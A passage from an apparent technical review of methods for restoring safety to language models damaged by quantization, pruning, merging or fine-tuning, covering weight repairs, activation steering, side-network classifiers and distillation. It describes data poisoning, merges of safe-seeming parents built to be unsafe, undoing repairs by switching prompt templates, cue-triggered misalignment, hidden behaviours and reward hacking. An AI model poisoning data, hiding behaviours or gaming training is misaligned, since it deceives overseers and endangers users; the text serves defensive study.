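The researchers argue for updating only selected weights because safety depends on a small fraction of them and leaving the rest alone protects the model's general usefulness. Their results don't support either claim very well. Updating only a fifth of the weights left many harmful answers, and updating all of them gave the best score for general usefulness. Selection does save time. In a separate comparison on QLoRA models, DPO without selection and Q-resafe both reduced harmful answers to 2.4%, but DPO took 3.8 GPU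 hours and Q-resafe took 1.2. Training the model to imitate safe answers, without a worse answer for contrast, took 3.4 hours and left 26.9%.

Rounding is a limited obstacle to this repair because the learned change only has to persist through one more rounding step. Q-resafe was less successful when the training data used for quantization was harmful. On Llama, its attack success rate (ASR) was then about 13 points higher than the full-precision model's, compared with more than 80 points higher for the ordinary quantization methods.

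For AWQ, which involves no training, the researchers used a simpler version that keeps the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4. At one high-randomness sampling setting, the full-precision Llama answered 29.8% of requests harmfully, the AWQ version 37.1% and the mixed-precision version 30.6%. Keeping 10% of the weights at 16 bits would increase memory use from an average of 4 bits per weight to 5.2.

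### Building safety into the rounding

Because the original is available, a developer can also quantize it again with a method that protects safety from the start. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* proposes one called contrastive alignment quantization, or CAQ. It extends a standard technique in which the quantizer multiplies a layer's weights W by a matrix T, and the layer's input X by the inverse of T:

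WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X).

Before rounding, the two sides are exactly equal. After rounding they are not, and some choices of T lose much less than others. Standard methods look for the T that keeps the quantized model's output closest to the original's. CAQ looks for the T that minimises

KL(aligned ‖ quantized) − α·KL(pre-trained ‖ quantized).

CAQ's first term pulls the quantized model's predictions towards the aligned model's, and its second term pushes them away from the pre-trained model's. CAQ computes the first term on the aligned model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second on the 500 tokens where the aligned and pre-trained models differ most. It needs only 128 passages of ordinary text and no safety data.

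The push has to be restricted because the formula doesn't limit it. If the pre-trained model gives a token a probability of 50% and the aligned model gives it 10%, then with α at 0.75, the loss from that token keeps falling as the quantized model's probability for it approaches zero, far below the aligned model's. When the researchers applied the push to the whole vocabulary with α at 1, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from about 8 to 69,031. With the push limited to 500 tokens, it stayed at 8.4.

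They stored both weights and activations in 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. Scores are percentages of correct answers on SafetyBench:

| Model | Pre-trained | Aligned, full precision | Best other 4-bit method | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

CAQ scored highest each time, by small margins. Much of its lead on Llama 3.1 depends on setting α to 0.75, since four other values scored between 58.1 and 59.0 and an ordinary objective in the same framework scored 58.0. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the safe option but still comply with harmful requests. CAQ also did best in a test of Qwen2's refusals on AdvBench.

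For a 7-billion-parameter model, CAQ takes 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU, four minutes more than the method it extends. It mainly requires access to both the aligned and the pre-trained weights. Q-resafe needs only the original model's answers, so someone who downloaded a quantized model can also use it if they can query the original through a paid service.

### Repairing fine-tuning damage during quantization

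Many developers fine-tune a model and then quantize it before release. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use that second step to repair damage from the first:

1. On the aligned checkpoint, train a linear probe for each layer that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones by their hidden states. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the same probes serve every model fine-tuned from that checkpoint.
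2. Quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, with adjustable settings for how to scale the numbers and where to cut off extreme weights.
3. For harmless prompts, choose settings that keep the layer's output close to what it was before rounding.
4. For harmful prompts, choose settings that push the rounded hidden state h towards the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

The loss in step 4 is log(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), where w and b define the probe. A hidden state on the harmful side, with w·h + b = 2, has a loss of 0.13, while one on the harmless side, at −2, has a loss of 2.13. The method never trains the model's weights directly. In effect, it picks a pattern of rounding error that favours refusal. This is plausible given Kaya's finding that the pattern determines which way behaviour shifts. It also fits Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which a compromised model refused again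 once it received the right hidden state.

The table shows the results at 8 bits. Harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data unless the first column lists a different percentage. The task score for general instructions is accuracy on MMLU. All figures are percentages.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | After Q-realign | Task score before | After Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
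| Llama 2 7B, instructions, 5% harmful | 40.4 | 7.9 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instructions, 20% harmful | 51.0 | 11.0 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 56.5 | 12.7 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 21.5 | 3.5 | 27.3 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructions | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

These large improvements take little work. Tan and colleagues report that repairing a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the method needs only 7 GB of GPU memory because it handles one layer at a time. The method requires harmful prompts but no safe answers to them. It still uses the aligned checkpoint as its reference, since the probes come from it.

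Neither column of results measures over-refusal, and pushing hidden states towards "harmful" could easily cause it. Step 3 guards against this only for harmless prompts like those in the calibration set. The 8-bit format also introduces relatively small errors. At 4 bits, the settings would have to control much larger errors as well as restore refusals.

### Putting back a few pruned weights

Pruning keeps the weights that matter most for ordinary performance, so it is likely to delete some that matter mainly for safety, like those Wei and colleagues found. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models that take images as well as text. Removing half the weights using the Wanda score raised the attack success rate (ASR) on all six, by 3 to 15 points.

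Their repair copies a few of the deleted weights back from the original model:

1. Find the attention heads that matter most for safety. An attention head is one of the parallel parts of a layer that let the model draw on earlier text or on the image. Almost switch off each head in turn, and measure how much this changes the model's response to harmful requests.
2. In the most important heads, score every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary tasks.
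3. Restore the deleted weights that rank high for safety and only narrowly missed being kept for their usefulness.

The researchers measure success by the share of the lost safety that comes back:

(ASR after pruning − ASR after repair) / (ASR after pruning − original ASR).

For Qwen2-VL, this is (22.2 − 16.8)/(22.2 − 6.8), or about 35%. The ASRs in the table are averages over two sets of harmful requests.

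| Model | Original ASR | After pruning | After repair | Lost safety restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8 | 22.2 | 16.8 | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 15.3 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 17% |

The only model that recovered completely had lost only three points. The three models that lost the most recovered between 17% and 35% of what they had lost. The repair restored fewer than two in every 10,000 deleted weights, so it hardly affects the model's size. Task scores mostly stayed within half a point or improved, except for Llama 3.2 Vision, which lost about two points.

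This repair restores so few weights that a developer would have enough memory to restore many more. Choosing them is difficult, though, because Li and colleagues also found that some weights make a model less safe. Restoring weights may also not be enough, because each restored weight still works within a network that has lost half its connections. Further training with the original model as teacher, as in Q-resafe, would let the remaining weights adjust, but combining it with restoration remains untested on these models.

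### When several parents make one model

People usually merge models to combine skills, such as maths and medical knowledge. Public sites host tens of thousands of such merges, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026). It cites *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) as showing that simply merging skill models into an aligned model makes it less safe. Later studies found sharp rises in harmful answers in the worst cases.

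Merging can make a model unsafe even when only one of the source models is unsafe. When Hu and colleagues mixed aligned models with their pre-trained versions, ToxiGen safety scores fell and settled at around the pre-trained models' level.

Merging parent models that are each safe can also produce an unsafe model. Suppose an aligned model has a refusal strength of 1.0 and needs 0.5 to refuse harmful requests reliably. One fine-tuned version loses 0.3 and another loses 0.4, so both still refuse. Adding both sets of weight changes to the aligned model leaves it with 0.3, which is too little to refuse reliably. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can produce this effect deliberately, with parents that pass safety tests on their own. The merged model therefore needs its own safety tests, even if its parents passed theirs.

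One reply is to include safety in the merge as if it were another skill. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) introduces a method called MergeAlign for this. It takes two task vectors that start from the same pre-trained model, one leading to a specialist and the other to an aligned model, and adds a weighted average of the two to the pre-trained weights. Algebraically, this is the same as averaging the specialist and the aligned model directly:

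θ₀ + (1 − λ)(θ_specialist − θ₀) + λ(θ_aligned − θ₀) = (1 − λ)θ_specialist + λθ_aligned.

On Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance, it made the models substantially safer at little or no cost to their specialist knowledge.

Yi and colleagues applied their masking method, SOMF, to a merge of four models, which they had fine-tuned separately from one aligned 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese, Hindi, English and maths. They left out a fifth model, trained on code, because it interfered with the others. SOMF learns a single mask for all four task vectors, so a weight that looks unsafe returns to its aligned value whichever model changed it. SOMF trains the mask on the merged model, so the mask can respond to changes that are harmful only in combination.

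The experiments covered four merging methods. Scores are again wins minus losses, and each range covers the two versions of SOMF. The aligned model scored 76 on CatQA and 53 on BeaverTails.

| Merging method | CatQA, merged | After SOMF | BeaverTails, merged | After SOMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 39 | 77–83 | 29 | 33–35 |
| Added task vectors | 57 | 77–82 | 34 | 37–38 |
| TIES | 50 | 79–81 | 23 | 35–36 |
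| DARE | 33 | 70–77 | 25 | 35–43 |

TIES drops the smallest weight changes and, where the models changed the same weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in one direction. Like the single-model repairs, SOMF recovered the aligned model's score on CatQA but not on BeaverTails. The merged models mostly kept their skills, with some losses in maths. The model merged by plain averaging scored 11.3% on GSM8K before the repair and 8.2% or 11.8% after it, depending on the version.

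Most of the damage here came from fine-tuning, not merging. The four fine-tuned models were already less safe than the aligned one, and in all but one comparison the merged model was safer than their average. The experiment shows that one mask can repair damage from several sources. It is weaker evidence that a mask can repair a merged model whose parent models were each safe on their own.

### Who chooses the reference

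Every model in that experiment came from one aligned checkpoint, which made the choice of reference obvious. The choice is often less clear for public merges, because the parent models may share only a pre-trained ancestor that never learned to refuse, and each may have had different safety training from a different developer.

Whoever merges the models chooses which parent to use as the safety reference, and that choice sets the standard for success. Suppose one parent answers 5% of harmful requests and another answers 20%. A merged model that answers 15% counts as an improvement only if the second parent is the reference. The parent with the lowest ASR may refuse too many harmless requests, and a repair based on it would pass this on to the merged model. A better choice is the parent the person would be willing to release unchanged, judged on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

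Trusted data can partly replace the choice of reference model. SOMF learns its mask from pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so the people who labelled those pairs also influence what the merged model refuses. But when the mask resets a weight to an earlier value, that value can only come from the reference model.

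## Can safety be restored at run time, leaving the weights alone?

All the repairs described so far change the weights. Run-time repairs instead leave the compromised weights alone and correct the model's activations, the numbers it computes from those weights for each token it reads or writes. Most of these repairs act on the hidden states.

In activation steering, a few lines of extra code add a direction v to the hidden state h at a chosen layer:

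h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The later layers then work from h′ instead of h. A safety vector changes the weights once, while steering repeats its correction at every token and stops as soon as someone removes the code.

### Finding a direction from contrasting examples

The direction is the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of text that differ in one trait. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) over honest answers and (1, 5) over dishonest ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), which points towards honesty. Whatever the two averages share cancels out. The calculation is the same for real hidden states, which have thousands of numbers.

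*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) computes an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user then asks about the work. The model answers under two versions of the prompt, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers average the model's hidden states over each answer.

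They then used logistic regression, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups. The steering direction, which is at right angles to this boundary, was close to the plain difference of averages, with a mean cosine of 0.94 across layers. Unlike the difference of averages, logistic regression also provides a boundary, which shows which tokens need correcting.

Steering worked best when it was applied at about layer 26 of 80 and covered the prompt as well as the answer. The model's honesty score was 24 out of 100 when a system prompt told it to deflect. Steering every token raised the score to 62–77, depending on the method, while steering only the answer raised it to 38–42.

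### Correcting only some tokens

Adding the same vector everywhere also disturbs tokens that were fine already. On the undamaged Llama, it cost about 13 points on MMLU. Herbster and colleagues therefore designed two methods that first measure ρ, the token's position along the honesty direction, and change the token only if ρ is below the boundary m:

- Target steering moves every such token to the same position, μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ for honest answers.
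- Mirror steering adds 2α(m − ρ) to the token's position. With α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it.

If the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 5, target steering moves tokens at −1 and −0.1 both to 5. Mirror steering at α = 4, the strength used in the experiments, moves them to 7 and 0.7, so a token near the boundary changes little. The difference matters because, in Llama, the tokens of ordinary text such as exam questions often fell near or below the honesty boundary. Target steering lowered the MMLU score from 82.2 to 65.8, while mirror steering lowered it to 78.9.

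### Honesty returned, but alignment only partly

Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which caused emergent misalignment. They steered the damaged model with the honesty direction extracted from the aligned model. MASK, the benchmark in the last row, tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure to lie.

| Measure | Aligned model | Damaged | Target steering | Mirror steering |
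|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers (%) | 0.0 | 40.7 | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Average alignment score (out of 100) | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Honest answers on MASK (%) | 56.3 | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |

Steering removed 41–49% of the misaligned answers, but it also raised honesty to 18–23 points above the aligned model's level. The same steering raised the undamaged model's MASK score to 81.2% and 75.5%, almost the same as the steered damaged model's scores. Steering therefore seems to set honesty at a new level regardless of where it started, rather than reverse the effect of fine-tuning.

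The gap between the two measures suggests that much of the misalignment was not dishonesty. A model can recommend a reckless investment without contradicting anything it says elsewhere, so it can do well on MASK and still give dangerous advice. Stronger honesty steering probably wouldn't fix that. The trait used to build the steering direction is also a poor test of the repair, because it is the trait most likely to improve.

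Steering may work better with a direction more closely tied to the specific fault. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who linked emergent misalignment to a feature for morally questionable characters, steered misaligned GPT-4o models away from that feature. This suppressed the misalignment at steering strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They needed the original GPT-4o to find the feature, so this repair also depends on having the aligned checkpoint.

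Honesty steering may be more useful for finding damage than for repairing it. In AuditBench, an AI investigator questions models that researchers have trained to hide a particular behaviour. The investigator uncovered the behaviour in about 83–91% of cases when it could steer the model towards honesty, compared with 42–44% without steering.

### Steering towards refusal

The obvious way to restore lost refusals is to add the refusal direction, but this can easily cause over-refusal. Chhabra and colleagues compared run-time methods with their own method, SPECTRA, which writes the direction into the weights. Plain steering raised refusals of ordinary instructions by an average of 94 percentage points, and a method that steers only when the prompt meets a condition raised them by 62 points. The researchers were testing rivals to their own method, and better tuning might have reduced these increases.

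The condition has to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones reliably. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the target model's own hidden states to judge whether a prompt was harmful, and added a direction taken from Llama 2's aligned chat model only if it was. In finance, medical and maths models, harmful answers fell from 32–38% to zero, and accuracy on the three subjects did not change. Even with jailbreaks, the rate was at most 0.2%.

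Those models came from the pre-trained Llama 2, so the method gave them safety they had never had. The subject tests are also weak evidence about over-refusal.

### A safety network for each checkpoint

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, don't steer the model at all. They attach a small side network that reads the model's hidden states, decides whether a prompt is harmful, and sends harmful prompts to a refusal. The compromised model answers everything else as before. Because fine-tuning changes the hidden states, each checkpoint gets its own side network:

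1. Run 50 prompts from the model's task through the checkpoint. At each layer, average the hidden states at the last token. These averages are the checkpoint's fingerprint.
2. Feed the fingerprint to a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. In under a minute, it produces a side network with 12 layers, about 3–4% of the size of the main model.
3. For each new prompt, let the side network compute a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). Refuse if the score is above 0.5.

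Each layer of the side network receives a mixture of the main model's hidden state and its own previous one:

input = μ·W·h_main + (1 − μ)·h_side.

W shrinks the main model's hidden state to a quarter of its width, and μ sets the balance between the two.

Preparing the hypernetwork takes far more work than using it to repair a model. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model separately on 18 ordinary datasets and trained a side network for each checkpoint, using about 7,000 examples from BeaverTails along with ordinary prompts. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce similar side networks from the fingerprints. They tested it on models fine-tuned on four other datasets and repeated the whole process with three different splits. The method could suit a company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one base model, but a different base model would need a new hypernetwork.

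Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to 19–31% on three sets of harmful requests. HyperSafe reduced it to below 1% on every checkpoint. The table gives averages over the 12 test tasks, with harmful answers measured on HEx-PHI. "One refusal" is the ten-step repair from *Safety at One Shot*.

| Model | Harmful answers, aligned (%) | Fine-tuned | One refusal | HyperSafe | Task score, fine-tuned | One refusal | HyperSafe |
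|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.7 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

The single refusal reduced task skill far more here than in its original study. Llama's score on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 86.6% to 18.8%, while its score on yes-or-no questions stayed at 87.2%. A tendency to refuse or avoid harmless questions could explain the drop, but Aliev and colleagues don't report what the wrong answers looked like.

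HyperSafe lowered task scores only slightly on average, though two of Llama's tasks lost more than 3 points. Any harmless prompt that the side network blocks lowers the task score, so these results test for over-refusal on ordinary work, but not on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Training data mattered more than most design details. Without the instruction-following datasets, the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

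It is less clear how much a separate network for each checkpoint helps. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, missed 6.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests and 6.7% of HEx-PHI's, while HyperSafe missed almost none. But the two also differ in training data and design, so a fairer test would use a single side network shared by all checkpoints. Aliev and colleagues don't report such a test. When they made fingerprints without prompts from the model's own task, average task accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

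HyperSafe also can't repair changed values, because the side network passes harmless questions on to the compromised model. Steering can at least change how the model answers them.

### Easy to undo, for everyone

Run-time repair is easy to reverse because it leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. If it causes problems, the operator can weaken it or switch it off. The model also usually keeps its task skill, as long as the repair rarely acts on ordinary prompts.

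The extra computation is small. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.3-70B with or without steering, although they tested only one conversation at a time. HyperSafe runs its side network on every prompt but doesn't slow down the generation of ordinary answers. Steering takes more effort to set up than to run, because the right layer and strength differ between models.

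The main weakness of run-time repair is that the protection is separate from the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run them without the extra code and get the compromised model back, with no training or technical skill. Run-time repair therefore suits a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, but is a poor choice for a model that anyone can download. Customers who can reach a model only through another company's interface can't use it either, because it requires access to the hidden states.

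### Would the compromised model's own direction do?

For refusals, a direction taken from the aligned model works better than one taken from the model being steered. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues steered each model with its own directions, harmful answers did not clearly decrease. Subtracting those directions reduced harmful answers but made the replies vague or irrelevant. These models had never had safety training, though, so they may have had no useful refusal direction.

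Chhabra and colleagues' medical Llama is a better test, because its developers had started from an aligned model. The aligned model's direction protected the medical model far better than the medical model's own direction did, although fine-tuning had weakened the signal along both by about the same amount. The aligned direction worked better because it was more selective. At the last token of the prompt, SPECTRA's push was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones along the aligned direction, but only slightly stronger along the medical model's own.

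The refusal direction also moves during training. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed it while fine-tuning two Llama models and a Qwen model on reasoning and dialogue. In all three, it drifted from the original direction, fastest at the start of training and strongly in the layers nearest the output. Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, but they never computed that direction in the damaged model, so they showed only that the original direction still has an effect.

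When a model's values have changed, a direction computed from the damaged model itself is more promising, because fine-tuning has strengthened the trait to be removed and the model shows plenty of it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice and computed a misalignment direction from the resulting model. Removing that direction from the model's activations reduced the misalignment, but removing a direction computed from a copy trained on insecure code made it worse. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Using a direction from another damaged model is therefore risky unless the damage was very similar.

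The aligned model may contain the relevant directions before any damage occurs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted a small set of them from an undamaged Qwen 2.5 14B by contrasting reckless and cautious speakers. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. This prevented the damage rather than repairing it, and also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data. No one has yet compared steering a misaligned model with its own direction to steering it with the aligned model's, which would show how much less effective repair is without the aligned checkpoint.

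## Does a repair hold when prompts change or training continues?

Most repairs pass tests that closely resemble the data used to make them. A researcher adjusts the model using harmful requests in one format, then tests it on other harmful requests in the same format. A good score shows that the repair works on new requests in that format, but it is weak evidence that the repair will hold in other formats or after further training.

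The format matters because software puts a user's message into a prompt template before the model receives it. The template usually adds markers for whose turn it is and may add a system prompt. Developers recommend one template for each chat model, called its native template, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can use another. This choice affects safety even in undamaged models. Llama 2 7B answered 1.7% of one set of harmful requests in its native template and 18.6% in a minimal one.

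### Repairing without knowing the format of the damage

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) report those figures in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, which studies repairs made without knowing which template the harmful training data used. In their scenario, an attacker publishes training data that teaches a useful skill but also contains harmful answers. A developer trains a model on this data, and the model learns the skill and starts complying with harmful requests.

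The researchers created this kind of damage in Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used three tasks (database queries, dialogue summaries and computer commands) and mixed 1,500 harmful examples into each. The training data came in the native template, a minimal one or a custom one that stood for the attacker's own design. They then tried four existing repairs:

- RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights.
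- Partial rollback, which resets selected weights to their aligned values.
- Token-weighted training, which gives some tokens of an answer more influence than others, so that safety extends beyond the opening words.
- Representation correction, which moves the model's hidden states back towards safe ones.

The table shows some results for Llama 2 on database queries. Each cell gives the task score, then the attack success rate (ASR) on 700 harmful prompts, both in per cent. The last row is the researchers' own method. Before repair, the models scored about 61% on the task and had an ASR of 62–65% when tested with the prompt template used in the fine-tuning that degraded their safety.

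| Repair | Damage native, repair native | Damage native, repair minimal | Damage custom, repair native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | 60.0 / 6.3 | 3.6 / 53.1 | 57.5 / 47.6 |
| Partial rollback | 58.8 / 30.9 | 41.1 / 28.9 | 57.2 / 84.0 |
| Token-weighted training | 35.8 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 49.9 | 37.2 / 5.1 |
| Representation correction | 58.2 / 3.1 | 48.1 / 46.3 | 59.0 / 3.3 |
| Routed distillation | 62.6 / 2.4 | 56.6 / 28.3 | 61.2 / 2.3 |

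The safety vector and representation correction worked well when both templates were native. When the repairer used the minimal template on the same damaged model, the model still answered about half of the harmful requests after either repair, and the safety vector also destroyed the model's skill.

The researchers tested each model in the template used to repair it, which limits what these results show. Some of the harmful answers in the middle column reflect a weakness that Llama 2 had from the start, since the aligned checkpoint had an ASR of 18.6% in the minimal template. The last column shows how the models behave in the native template, so its low figures don't prove that the models would refuse in the attacker's custom template.

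Some repairs failed even when the templates matched. In one comparison, the researchers used the attacker's custom template for both repair and testing. The safety vector reduced the ASR only slightly, from the damaged model's 65.0% to 62.1%, and partial rollback raised it to 87.0%. Partial rollback had done far better in Yang and colleagues' own experiments, so its success seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

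The damage can depend on the prompt template. A Llama 2 model damaged in the minimal template answered 62.7% of harmful requests in that template but only 26.6% in the native one. Testing only in the native template would have underestimated the damage by more than half.

### Routed distillation

Guo, Ma and colleagues propose a repair that depends less on the template. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce another model's predictions. Their version uses two teachers and chooses between them according to the kind of prompt:

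1. Make a copy of the compromised model to serve as the student. Freeze the compromised model and the aligned checkpoint, which serve as the teachers.
2. Mix harmful prompts with examples of the task, and put them all in the repairer's template.
3. On harmful prompts, train the student to match the aligned checkpoint's probabilities for each next token.
4. On task prompts, train it to match the compromised model's probabilities.

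Comparing every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the loss covers only the teacher's K most likely tokens individually and treats the rest as a single group. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss at each position is

Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)] + q_rest log(q_rest/p_rest),

where the sum runs over the K tokens. The experiments mostly used K = 50. For a small example, let K be 2 and suppose the aligned checkpoint starts its answer with "I" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 15% of the time, while the student gives each word 10%. The loss is then about 1.59, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. On task prompts the loss starts at zero, because the student is an exact copy of its teacher.

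With the native template, this repair brought the attack success rate (ASR) on database models to 2.1–2.4% for Llama, 6.6–11.1% for Qwen and 5.1–5.6% for Gemma, whichever template was in use when the damage occurred. The aligned checkpoints scored 1.7%, 9.3% and 2.4% in the same template. Task scores hardly changed or rose slightly. For Llama, 1,500 training examples were enough, and the repair took about 15 minutes.

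Most of the repair's effect comes from the aligned checkpoint. In an experiment where both damage and repair used the minimal template, leaving out the second teacher lowered the task score only from 60.7% to 56.3%, and the ASR was similar. The method therefore needs a working copy of the aligned checkpoint, but it doesn't need trusted answers to the harmful prompts because the model being repaired learns from the checkpoint's predictions.

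### The risk that remains

The researchers tested whether users could undo a repair by changing the template. They damaged and repaired Llama models in the native template, then tested them in the minimal one. Switching templates raised the ASR from 2.4% to 19.7% for models repaired with routed distillation, from 3.1% to 22.3% for representation correction, and from 6.3% to 24.1% for the safety vector. The ASR reached 36.4% for token-weighted training and 42.3% for partial rollback.

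Guo, Ma and colleagues conclude that all these repairs depend on the prompt and that none is durable. That is a fair warning to anyone deploying such a model, but it is harsh on routed distillation. The aligned checkpoint's ASR in the minimal template was 18.6%, so routed distillation had restored the model almost exactly to its original level in both templates, which partial rollback and token-weighted training clearly had not done.

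Repairing with the wrong template is a more serious problem. When the damage was done with the native template and the repair used the minimal one, 35.6% of harmful requests still succeeded in the native template after routed distillation with 1,500 examples. More than four times as much data lowered this only to 26.0%. Repairing with the native template and the full dataset lowered it to 1.8%. The native template is therefore the better starting point when the history of the damage is unknown, and it is also the one most users will encounter.

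Routed distillation also assumes that the compromised model behaves well on task prompts. If the fault is in the task, as with a model that learned to write insecure code, the second teacher would pass it on to the student. The researchers tested only harmful requests, so their results don't show what would happen to a model whose values had changed.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that a repair can remove nearly all misalignment on ordinary prompts but leave some that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

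In their main experiment on repair, they first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done, and then trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. The prompts in these conversations came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote new answers. To test the result, they asked eight harmless questions 100 times each and repeated the whole process with three random seeds. They asked the questions both in the ordinary way and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

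After 10,000 conversations, the model looked aligned on the ordinary questions, and its score on a truthfulness test was close to the original model's. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which the researchers describe as ten times the ordinary rate. That ratio is rough because both rates are tiny. The researchers give the ordinary rate as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another, and 0.41% of 2,400 answers is only about ten, which came from two of the eight questions. The undamaged GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

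The repair worked very well even under the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues note from earlier work that, before any repair, coding cues can raise the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code from 20% to 65%. Still, the remaining fault is probably real, because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with a second set of harmless data, and with other coding cues, such as a note that the user is a Python programmer.

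### Much higher rates from mixed data

The study's most alarming figures come from a different experiment, which mixed good and bad data in the same training run. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the coding prompt. At 90% insecure code, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. On ordinary prompts, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in all these mixtures.

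The difference probably arises because mixed training keeps rewarding both good and bad behaviour, so the model can fit all of the data by behaving badly in coding contexts and well elsewhere. In the two-stage experiment, nothing rewards the bad behaviour once the repair begins, so even repair data that contains no code can weaken that behaviour.

A developer who tested a model trained on mixed data with ordinary questions might never realise that it needed repair. The cue that triggers misalignment can be a subject as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

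Safety training can also leave a fault much larger than 0.41%. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that became misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. The safety training probably had not covered agent tasks.

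This suggests choosing repair data that covers the context in which the model was damaged. Wang and colleagues' repair with secure code should address the part of the fault that appears only under certain prompts more directly than repair with general conversation does, but nobody seems to have compared the two under a coding prompt.

### A repair dataset that harmed a clean model

In 2026 a small independent project tried to reproduce the two-stage experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B. The project started from a version of the model trained on bad medical advice, because training on insecure code had not made Qwen broadly misaligned. Further training on 10,000 of the same harmless conversations cut the share of misaligned answers from 16.5% to 3.3%. The project then looked for a cue that would bring the misalignment back, but system prompts about medicine did not do so.

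The control, an undamaged Qwen trained on the same conversations, unexpectedly gave misaligned answers too. It did so on 2.1% of questions under a plain system prompt, and on 5.0% when the prompt also stated that the model was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The original model gave none under either prompt. Qwen's software adds that statement by default, and the experimenter hadn't noticed that it was in all 10,000 training conversations, which had made it a cue for misaligned answers.

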